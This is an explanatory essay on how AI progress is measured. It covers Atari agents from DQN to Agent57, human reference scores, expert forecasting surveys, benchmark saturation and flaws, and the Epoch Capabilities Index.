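| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The highest percentages come partly from weak human play. In Video Pinball, the tester scored only 6% higher than random button-pressing, so the formula divides by a very small difference. In Tennis, DQN lost on average but still scored 143% because the tester lost by more.

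Montezuma's Revenge shows that DQN lacked an effective way to explore. A player may need hundreds of correct actions to earn the first points. An agent that explores by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it has almost no rewards to learn from.

Researchers usually summarise dozens of games in one number, and the result depends heavily on which number they choose. DQN's mean over the 49 games was 241%, far above the human tester, but its median was 93.5%, slightly below the tester, and it beat the tester on only 23 games. Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout account for almost half of the total behind the mean, which falls to about 136% without them. Bellemare and colleagues had warned in 2012 that a few games could dominate an average, and recommended also reporting the share of games on which an agent reaches each level.

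Scores also depend on how a test begins. Atari games are deterministic, meaning the same actions always lead to the same result, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of moves. The standard test is meant to prevent this by making the agent wait a random number of steps, up to 30, before it starts. A stricter test starts the agent from 100 positions in a human expert's games and lets it play for up to 30 minutes. The table gives results for both tests, with the last column counted from the published scores.

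| Agent | Start of the game | Mean | Median | Games above 100%, of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | After a short random wait | 241% | 93.5% | 23 |
| DQN | From an expert's positions | 122% | 47.5% | 14 |
| Double DQN | After a short random wait | 330% | 114.7% | 31 |
| Double DQN | From an expert's positions | 273% | 88.4% | 21 |

Human reference scores also vary between papers. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a human score of 16,927 for Beam Rider, compared with 5,775 in the Nature paper. DQN's 6,846 points therefore give a human-normalised score of 120% with the lower reference and 39% with the higher one. For Assault, the *Dueling Network* paper has the lower human score, which raises the same DQN result from 246% to 604%. A human-normalised score is meaningful only alongside the human score and test conditions behind it. *Revisiting the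 Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers were evaluating agents in so many ways that comparisons between papers had become a concern.

### From DQN to Agent57

Two early successors to DQN show what a better method and more computing power each contributed. Double DQN, the second agent in the table, corrects a bias in DQN's update rule, which takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates and so often picks one that is too high by chance. Double DQN uses one copy of the network to choose the action and the other to estimate its value, so a chance overestimate in one copy has less effect. The network design, settings and amount of play stayed the same, so the rise in the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% came from the method alone.

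Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues instead spread DQN over many machines in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Their version, Gorila, had a mean score of 495%, twice DQN's, but a median of 96%. Van Hasselt and colleagues caution that Gorila's design differs too much for a direct comparison. Still, judging by these figures, extra computing power seems to have mostly raised scores in games DQN already played well.

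The same pattern held for years. By 2019 two much stronger agents, MuZero and R2D2, beat the human reference on 51 and 52 of 57 games. They scored above 1,000% on some games, but on the few where they fell short they often learned nothing at all. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, set out to close those gaps, and theirs was the first agent to exceed the human reference on every game. They combined three ideas:

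- **A bonus for novelty.** The agent gets an extra reward for reaching situations unlike those it has seen earlier in the same game or earlier in training. It can therefore keep exploring a game like Montezuma's Revenge before it has scored any points.
- **Several ways of playing.** One network learns 32 strategies, from very exploratory ones to ones that care only about the score. They also look ahead by different amounts, with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999. A reward 1,000 steps away is worth almost nothing at 0.99 but keeps 90% of its value at 0.9999.
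- **A controller.** A simple program keeps track of which strategies have recently scored best and uses them more often.

Looking further ahead matters in Skiing, where the player gets a five-second penalty for each missed gate but learns the result only at the end of the run. An agent that heavily discounts distant rewards can't connect the penalty with a mistake near the start.

These improvements in method were aimed at specific failures. A forecaster who extended the upward trend in DQN's average score could not have predicted when an agent would first score a point in the hardest games.

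### How good the reference player was

Atari agents only had to beat a tester with a couple of hours of practice, rather than a world champion as Deep Blue did. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff and colleagues (2019) collected human world records for 58 games and converted them to the usual scale, on which random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%. Rainbow, an improvement on DQN, had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%. They concluded that claims of superhuman play based on the tester's scores were misleading.

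Asterix shows how much a program's normalized score depends on the person it is compared with. A beginner in the 2012 study averaged 620 points, the 2015 tester averaged 8,503, and the world record is 1,000,000. DQN's 6,012 points give it a normalized score of about 1,415% against the beginner, 70% against the tester and 0.6% against the record holder.

Badia and colleagues accept that the usual human reference score may understate what people can do, but defend it as a standard of reasonable performance. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputes the word "superhuman" even for agents that beat the reference on all 57 games, and proposes world records as the test. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) compares several agents with those records. In the first ten games alphabetically, Agent57 broke three records (Alien, Assault and Battle Zone), but in Asteroids it scored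 about 1% of the record.

A human record that took many hours to set is not comparable with the score of an agent whose game ends after 5 or 30 minutes. Some games also attract few serious competitors. The record for Assault is only 8,647 points, and a variant of DQN scored 11,477 in 2015. The records are still good evidence that passing 100% means reaching the level of a casual player, which is a much lower standard than the one Deep Blue met.

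### How much practice the agents needed

The second objection is that the programs play far more than people do. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives scores for Agent57 after 90 billion frames of each game. At the console's normal speed, that is more than 47 years of non-stop play, compared with about two hours of practice for the tester. Even at the emulator's top speed of 6,000 frames per second, a single copy of the game would take almost six months, so the researchers ran many copies at once. Cheap computing power let them make up for inefficient learning with far more practice.

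The same paper introduces MEME, an agent based on Agent57 but able to learn from far less play. The table lists both agents' scores on six games, along with the tester's scores from 2015 and the world records.

| Game | Human reference | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 200 million frames | World record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 6,875 | 3,094 | 252,890 | 41,049 | 251,916 |
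| Amidar | 1,676 | 330 | 28,671 | 7,363 | 104,159 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 2,778 | 763,477 | 861,781 | 1,000,000 |
| Asteroids | 13,157 | 2,423 | 105,058 | 217,587 | 10,506,650 |
| Battle Zone | 37,800 | 19,066 | 868,540 | 733,207 | 801,000 |
| Beam Rider | 5,775 | 2,057 | 283,845 | 68,535 | 999,999 |

After a billion frames, or more than six months of play, Agent57 was below the tester on all six games. MEME was well above the tester on all six after 200 million frames. In two years, better methods had greatly reduced the practice needed to reach the tester's level. The reduction was smaller at higher levels of play. In Alien, Amidar and Beam Rider, MEME's scores after 200 million frames were only 16% to 26% of Agent57's after 90 billion. With five times as much practice, MEME's score in Beam Rider was about a quarter lower.

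MEME's 200 million frames still amount to 39 days of play. The Atari 100k test allows only 100,000 decisions per game, or just under two hours of play at four frames per decision. EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learns a model of each game and uses it to look ahead, exceeded the human reference in both mean and median within that limit. Schwarzer and colleagues subtitled their 2023 paper on another program, BBF, "Human-level Atari with human-level efficiency". But the test covers only 26 games and leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, so these results don't show that two hours per game would be enough for the full set.

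Hours of play are also an imperfect way to compare people with programs. A person who sits down at Montezuma's Revenge already knows what keys and ladders are for, while an agent starts with random parameters. Bellemare and colleagues noted that it is hard to give a general learning program the same background knowledge. The tester's two hours came after a lifetime of learning about objects, so the comparison exaggerates how much faster people learn from scratch. The comparison is a fairer measure of usefulness, since many real tasks don't allow 47 years of practice.

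### Playing with a real joystick

In the emulator, the game waits while the agent chooses its next action. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by using a robot that watches the screen through a camera and moves an ordinary Atari joystick with small motors. The game keeps running while the robot reacts, and the joystick moves about 165 milliseconds after the screen changes, a delay similar to a person's reaction time. The whole system costs less than $1,000 to build.

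The agent learned on all six games tested, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in five and a half hours each. At normal speed that is about 1.2 million frames, less than a hundredth of what DQN used in 2015. It learned consistently across at least four runs per game, and nobody had to intervene in about 145 hours of experiments. The team measured average reward over time rather than human-normalised scores, so the results show that the agent improved but not how it compares with a person.

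Javed and colleagues then moved the trained agents to a second robot with the same design, and performance fell on all six games. In Pong the agent still moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing, because the second robot's timing was slightly different. The agents had learned skills that depended on tiny details of one machine, although a person who picks up a different joystick also has to adjust. In a further test on two games, the agents improved when they could continue learning on the new robot.

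### What the results show about generality

In 2015 Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that could handle a wide variety of challenging tasks. The phrase describes the method accurately, because the same procedure, with the same settings, learned to steer, shoot and bounce a ball without any programming for those tasks. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't have used their chess chips to play Breakout, and adapting Watson to a related quiz took weeks.

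A trained DQN agent was as narrow as Deep Blue. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well. To get good scores on 49 games, researchers had to train 49 networks, each from scratch. "An agent that plays 57 games" usually means one training method that has produced 57 separate networks.

The results also show less about how programs handle unfamiliar games than the test proposed in 2012 would have. In that test, researchers would develop a method on a few games, then run it once on games they had never used. By the time Agent57 appeared, the field had worked on the same 57 games for years, and Agent57's developers designed parts of it to solve problems that Skiing, Solaris and Montezuma's Revenge had exposed. Those problems matter well beyond Atari, so the solutions may be useful elsewhere. But a perfect record on 57 familiar games is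 weaker evidence of general ability than a good record on 57 new ones would be.

Like board games, Atari games have exact scores and allow almost unlimited practice. Google Research suggested that this kind of technology might one day let a user ask an app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. A trip has no running score, and a program can't practice it repeatedly in an emulator. The assistants that can now plan such a trip are language models, which learned mainly from text.

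## Using milestone dates to judge the pace of progress

Many writers treat milestones like Agent57's 2020 success on the standard Atari games as evidence that AI is advancing quickly. A date alone doesn't show how fast progress is, so they have compared milestone dates with the dates experts forecast, with the time machines took to get from beginner to champion, and with the time a new benchmark lasts before the best systems master it. All three comparisons depend on who chose the task, how hard developers worked on it and what counts as success.

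People can also argue that progress is slow because a milestone hasn't been reached. In a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser imagined someone who considers video games a good guide to human-level AI. This person might reason that no system can yet beat all the Atari games, so the PlayStation 3 games must be at least 15 years away. Muehlhauser admitted that he hadn't seen anyone base such estimates on much more than gut feeling.

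### Famous forecasts for chess and Go

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 39 years later. That summer, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, 19 years later.

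Judged by these two forecasts, progress was about four times slower than expected in chess and five times faster in Go. But people remember these forecasts because they were so wrong, which makes them a poor sample. Muehlhauser checked the original sources for many early predictions and found that later writers often exaggerate the hype in the best-known ones from 1956 to 1973. A fairer test needs a long list of forecasts compiled before their outcomes were known.

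### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) provides such a list. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when 32 milestones would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach the milestone in less than a year if it chose to. At least 24 people answered each question. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years when the average reached 50%.

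Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, judged whether developers had publicly met each of the 32 milestones by February 2023. The last column gives his verdicts.

| Milestone | Median date | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players | 2019 | No |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | No |
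| Outperform novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 2023 | No |
| Write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 2024 | Yes |
| Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, using no game-specific knowledge | 2025 | No |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2026 | No |
| Defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 2034 | No |
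| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, including thinking of the theorems | 2059 | No |

AlphaGo had beaten Lee two months before the survey began, so the researchers asked about a harder feat in their Go question. They noted that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played about 50,000 in his life.

Other researchers disagree with Levermore about Atari. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, count the milestone as met in March 2020, when DeepMind announced Agent57. Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey, checked the milestone's wording in *atari early* (2020). The human scores came from professional testers for at least 49 games, and she thought that, on a reasonable reading, the agent used no game-specific knowledge. She was less sure about the word "all", because Agent57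 had played 57 games and the console has hundreds. But researchers had picked 50 of the 57 semi-randomly, so she guessed that a good laboratory could master the rest within a year. She concluded that the milestone was more likely feasible than not.

Grace's argument is reasonable, but its weakest step is generalizing from 57 games to all of them, because researchers had been tuning their methods to those 57 for years. She considered whether a different set would have needed different methods and thought it unlikely.

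Even if Agent57 met the milestone, it's unclear how early it was. Averaging the respondents' curves gives a median date of 2025. Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 2026. Zhang and colleagues combined the same survey's answers by taking the median of the curves' parameters, which moved the date to late 2033. Agent57 was five, six or more than thirteen years early, depending on the calculation.

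The poker milestone has similar problems. In July 2019 Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at Texas hold'em, and both Zhang's team and Levermore count this as reaching the milestone. But Grace pointed out that the World Series of Poker includes several kinds of poker. One commenter on her post replied that its main event is Texas hold'em, and another noted that winning it means playing at tables of nine or ten, while Pluribus had played at tables of six.

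Forecasters can have trouble scoring even their own predictions. When Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored his forecasts for 2017, he found that he had forgotten to specify how to evaluate some of the Atari ones.

### How accurate the researchers were

Levermore estimated that the respondents expected developers to meet about nine of the 32 milestones by February 2023. He judged that they had met ten, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 15. He also calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. Their score would have worsened to 0.27 if all their waiting times had been multiplied by 1.5, and to 0.29 if they had been divided by 1.5.

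Respondents predicted the total well but made errors about which milestones would come first. In Levermore's table, the median respondent gave at least even odds to eight milestones. Developers met four of them but missed Angry Birds, StarCraft, quick learning at Atari and folding laundry. The other six milestones they met each had a median forecast of ten years, and included transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. Progress was faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

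Zhang's team is stricter than Levermore, counting only two milestones from the 2016 survey as met by January 2022. The expected number was 3.9, but the difference is not statistically significant. One of the two is the Atari milestone, which Levermore does not count as met. The two counts differ partly because Levermore's runs 13 months later, into a period of rapid progress in language models, and partly because deciding whether a milestone has been met takes judgement.

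The word "feasible" is part of the difficulty. It covers milestones that a laboratory could reach but doesn't attempt, and outsiders can't check what a laboratory could have done. When Zhang's team surveyed researchers in 2019, they asked instead when someone would achieve the milestone and make it public. That is easier to check, but the date then depends on whether anyone tries. Although this version is harder to satisfy, respondents gave earlier dates than those given in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones.

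The largest forecasting error could be for the theorem-proving milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median forecast of 22 more years, or 2045, from the 2023 edition of the survey. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors, and mathematicians have had little time to judge how many merit publication in a top journal. If enough do, and the model worked autonomously, the milestone will have arrived about 33 years before the 2016 median.

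In the 2023 survey, a new sample forecast all 32 original milestones, including those that developers had arguably already met. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 milestones and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. This suggests that the previous year's progress surprised researchers somewhat. But the answers also depend on the form of the question. In 2016, respondents who were asked how long it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of composing a top-40 song gave a median answer of ten years. Those who were asked for the probability of this happening within ten years gave a median of only 27.5%.

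It is even less clear what an early milestone implies about human-level AI. In their 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between researchers' forecasts for the milestones and their forecasts for human-level machine intelligence. Researchers' milestone forecasts could therefore be quite accurate without giving much reason to trust their forecasts for human-level AI.

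### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts has measured how long machines took to cross the range of human skill, which avoids relying on anyone's expectations. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a figure of 49 years. The crossing started in 1957, when a program played at a beginner's Elo rating of about 800, and ended in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating of any person. A separate AI Impacts history of computer chess treats Deep Blue's 1997 win as the point when machines became superhuman, which would shorten the crossing to 40 years.

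AI Impacts (2020) made similar estimates for draughts and StarCraft. The estimate for Go comes from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and the one for labelling photographs comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

| Task | Part of the human range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best player | 49 |
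| Go | Beginner to above the best player | More than 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

These figures show that a program can play at a human level for decades without beating the best people. It is tempting to conclude as well that progress has sped up, since the crossing took 49 years in chess and only three in ImageNet. But the time depends on the width of the human range as well as the speed of progress:

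years to cross = width of the human range / yearly gain

Human skill in chess spans about 2,100 Elo points, and programs gained 43 points a year on average. If people differed by only 130 points, programs improving at the same speed would have crossed that range in three years.

The range of human performance on ImageNet may be narrow because few people have any reason to practise. AI Impacts set the lower end by asking five people to label photographs. Their error rates ran from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The upper end was the 5.1% error rate of one annotator who had practised on a few hundred images. AlexNet passed the lower level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another network passed the upper one in 2015 with 4.5%. AlexNet would not have reached the beginner's level if the best of the five had set it. If people trained at this from childhood, as chess players do, the top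 of the range might be much higher.

Records of early programs are also poor. The rating of 800 in 1957 comes from a graph by Moravec, and AI Impacts couldn't find a source for it. Early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments, so their ratings are informed guesses. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a separate project on the same question, had another gap in its data because developers had tested programs for some tasks only against experts.

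The top of the range can be uncertain too. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, in May 2017, but a three-game match doesn't show that it was stronger overall. Grace reasons from the fact that a new version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games that October. By the Elo formula, the new version would be the favourite against Ke if the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against him. That seems very likely given that the May version won the match, so 2017 is a reasonable end date.

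The method is harder to apply to human ability as a whole. Muehlhauser considered defining human-level AI as a machine that can do 95% of occupations as well as a typical worker. By the time a machine could do the last of those occupations this well, it would probably be far better than people at many others. Machines would cross the range of human ability at a different time in each occupation, so there would be no single crossing to measure.

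### How long benchmarks last

Saturation provides a third measure of pace. If the best systems need less and less time to master each new benchmark, progress may be speeding up. These four benchmarks appeared in 2025 and 2026:

- **Humanity's Last Exam** has 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in many academic subjects.
- **ARC-AGI-2** consists of puzzles in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids.
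- **FrontierMath Tier 4** contains the hardest problems in Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics.
- **ARC-AGI-3** consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score around launch | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | 48% in February 2026 | 13 months |
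| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 85% in February 2026 | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 98% in September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 63% or 99.9% in September 2026 | 6 months |

The February 2026 scores are Google's figures for its Gemini 3 Deep Think system, and newer models have probably passed them. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

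These gains are strong evidence that AI improved quickly on these kinds of problems. But a benchmark's lifetime also depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. Suppose each question has a rating on the Elo scale and a system's chance of answering it follows the Elo formula. If all the questions are equally hard, a system needs to gain about 1,020 points to go from 5% to 95% correct. If their ratings are spread evenly over 2,000 points, it needs about 2,090. At the same speed of progress, the second benchmark would last about twice as long.

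When every question on a test is about equally hard, scores can stay near zero for years while systems improve, then rise sharply. An observer who looks only at the scores would see a long stall followed by a breakthrough, though both would come partly from the choice of questions.

### Tasks that people choose, and the effort they attract

Designers of new benchmarks choose questions that current systems fail, because a test that every system passes can't tell them apart. But this makes the first scores artificially low. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, tested proposed questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer.

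Filtering questions can make a model's score rise later even if the model has not improved. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each question correctly, and designers keep only the questions it gets wrong on one attempt, so that its score on the remaining questions is 0%. If the same model tries them again and its errors are independent between attempts, it will score about 20%. This increase is too small to explain a rise from under 5% to 85%, but it makes comparisons with the earliest scores unreliable.

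People who write forecasting questions have a different bias. They tend to choose tasks that researchers are already working on, because distant tasks are hard to describe precisely. The 2016 survey's Atari, Go and Angry Birds questions all referred to existing programs or contests. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be reached within ten years. Reaching many of these would be good evidence that researchers solve the problems they are already working on, but weaker evidence about problems nobody has started on.

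Money and talent go to the milestones that attract attention. IBM built Deep Blue for chess, and DeepMind spent years on Go and Atari. Few companies would gain much prestige from winning at Angry Birds. Survey respondents in both 2016 and 2019 expected machines to reach that milestone first, but machines had still not beaten the best human players by Levermore's 2023 review. Grace noticed that the Angry Birds contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better. A forecast can therefore affect the date it predicts, and a milestone may be late only because people worked on something else.

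### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Models learn from enormous amounts of text, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. A model that has seen an answer may repeat it without being able to solve similar problems. Sarma and colleagues report documented cases of this contamination across widely used tests, and recommend keeping some questions secret and adding new ones every month.

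Faulty questions can have the opposite effect. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, uses automated tests to check models' solutions to 500 real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A good programmer could therefore fail on about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

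The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Leaked problems raise scores and broken tests lower them, so a plateau at around 80% could mean that models had stopped improving or that the remaining tests were broken. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, even though people had screened its problems for quality (hence "Verified" in the name). Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September 2026.

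FrontierMath had errors too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 now has 43 problems instead of 50. The launch score of about 5% and Astra's 97.6% therefore come from different sets, but the corrections can't plausibly explain the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a system that scored 5% on the old set would have solved only about 9% of the sound problems.

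### One model with two scores

Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model. In an interactive test like ARC-AGI-3, the harness passes the state of the game to the model and sends back the model's moves. It also controls how much of the earlier play the model can refer to. A model that cannot refer to what it tried 50 moves ago may repeat its mistakes, even if it reasons well about the current position.

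The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the day of its release. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% with the second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model remembers. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the benchmark.

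The lower score is better for judging the pace of progress, because a comparison over time should change only the model, and ARC Prize treats this score as the like-for-like figure. Even that score rose very fast, from 0.5% in the spring to 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% in September. The higher score is more relevant to what the model can do with good software, which customers can also use. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if judged by the higher score, but is still in use if judged by the lower one.

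DQN's Atari scores also depended on the test conditions, but in that case the stricter test changed the task. The ARC Prize result shows that scores can differ widely even when the model and games stay the same.

### Whether achieved milestones stop counting

Many AI researchers complain that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. If critics can always dismiss a task in this way, no achievement could convince them. Chess is the standard example. As AI Impacts recounts, Claude Shannon wrote in 1949 that computer chess had no practical importance but might help with more significant problems. After Deep Blue won, a newspaper columnist denied that its methods were artificial intelligence.

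The reply is that such tasks turned out to require less intelligence than people had thought. Shannon's hope was reasonable if chess required something like general intelligence, but Deep Blue showed that fast search and a detailed evaluation function were enough. People who then gave chess less weight as a measure of progress were learning from the result. They could consistently believe that Deep Blue was a great achievement and that it brought human-level AI little closer.

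Probabilities make this clearer. The strength of a milestone as evidence for general ability depends on a ratio:

chance that a general system reaches it / chance that a narrow system reaches it

Suppose someone in 1960 was sure that a general system could become chess champion and thought a narrow one had a 1 in 100 chance. For that person, a program becoming champion would multiply the odds that it was general by 100. Once they learn that a narrow system can win too, that factor falls to about 1, and the victory is no evidence of generality.

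This reply works only if the critic can identify the shortcut. Deep Blue's shortcut was visible in its chips, which could only play chess. Its performance alone was a poor guide, since Kasparov said he sometimes saw deep intelligence and creativity in its moves. A critic who dismisses a result simply because a machine produced it can't use this reply.

The reply is harder to make about current language models, because the same model can write code, answer open-ended questions and prove theorems, which a separate trick for each task would not explain. The models might still all rely on one large shortcut, having trained on text that covers most of what people test them on. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to rule this out by using games with unfamiliar rules, and Astra's scores make the explanation less plausible, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra had human-level general intelligence.

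Critics can avoid the charge of moving the goalposts by saying in advance what would change their minds. The imaginary sceptic in Muehlhauser's 2016 example wanted to hear when AI had beaten Grand Theft Auto V using only the images on the screen. For such a commitment to be useful, the critic would also have to specify how much practice is allowed, whether developers may train the system on that game, and whether the same system must be able to do anything else.

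## Whether AI progress has accelerated

Most benchmarks don't last long enough to show whether AI progress is speeding up, so researchers combine many of them into one index. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and released models have kept roughly that pace since. Data from inside Anthropic suggest that its pace of progress doubled after October 2025, mostly because its researchers use AI. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence, and the effect is much smaller in the scores of released models.

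### What counts as acceleration

Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress, measured on a stated scale. It is easy to confuse with steady exponential growth, which also adds more each year. Suppose AI systems can complete one-hour tasks today and the length doubles every year. They gain one hour in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. Progress accelerates when measured in hours but is steady when measured in doublings. On a logarithmic scale, it accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. Chess ratings have the same ambiguity, since steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning against a fixed opponent.

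A total's growth rate can also rise while each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts at $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts at $1 billion and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

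### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams. It estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale, even if different people answered different questions. Ho and colleagues applied the idea to AI models and benchmarks with the equation

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If α is 1, it scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

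A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the published scores. The calculation can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. It uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose both, as they do for temperature. Adding five to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the equation predicts the same scores. It also predicts the same scores if every capability and difficulty doubles while every α halves. Epoch AI's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

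In the original paper's units, that gap was 0.84. On a benchmark with an α of 1, a model that scores 50% would score about 51% if it were one point better and 70% if it were 20 points better. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean a model is 15% more capable than one with 130.

Shifting the scale or multiplying it by a constant can't create or remove an acceleration, because a rate of progress that doubles in the old units also doubles in the new ones. But the spacing of the scale depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. A different curve could stretch or compress the top of the scale relative to the bottom, making steady progress look as if it were speeding up or slowing down.

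A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than the equation predicted, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

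### The break in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that had the highest score when they came out, then compared a straight line and a line with one bend as descriptions of their progress. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend.

The bent line fit the data best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an increase of about 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both, by odds of 13.5 to 1 on the first and 5.7 to 1 on the second. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on the first criterion and about 80% on the second.

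The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% confidence intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The scores of some record-setting models show why. The last column of the table is calculated from the scores and release dates.

| Model with the highest score | Release | Score | Points per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
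| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 15 |

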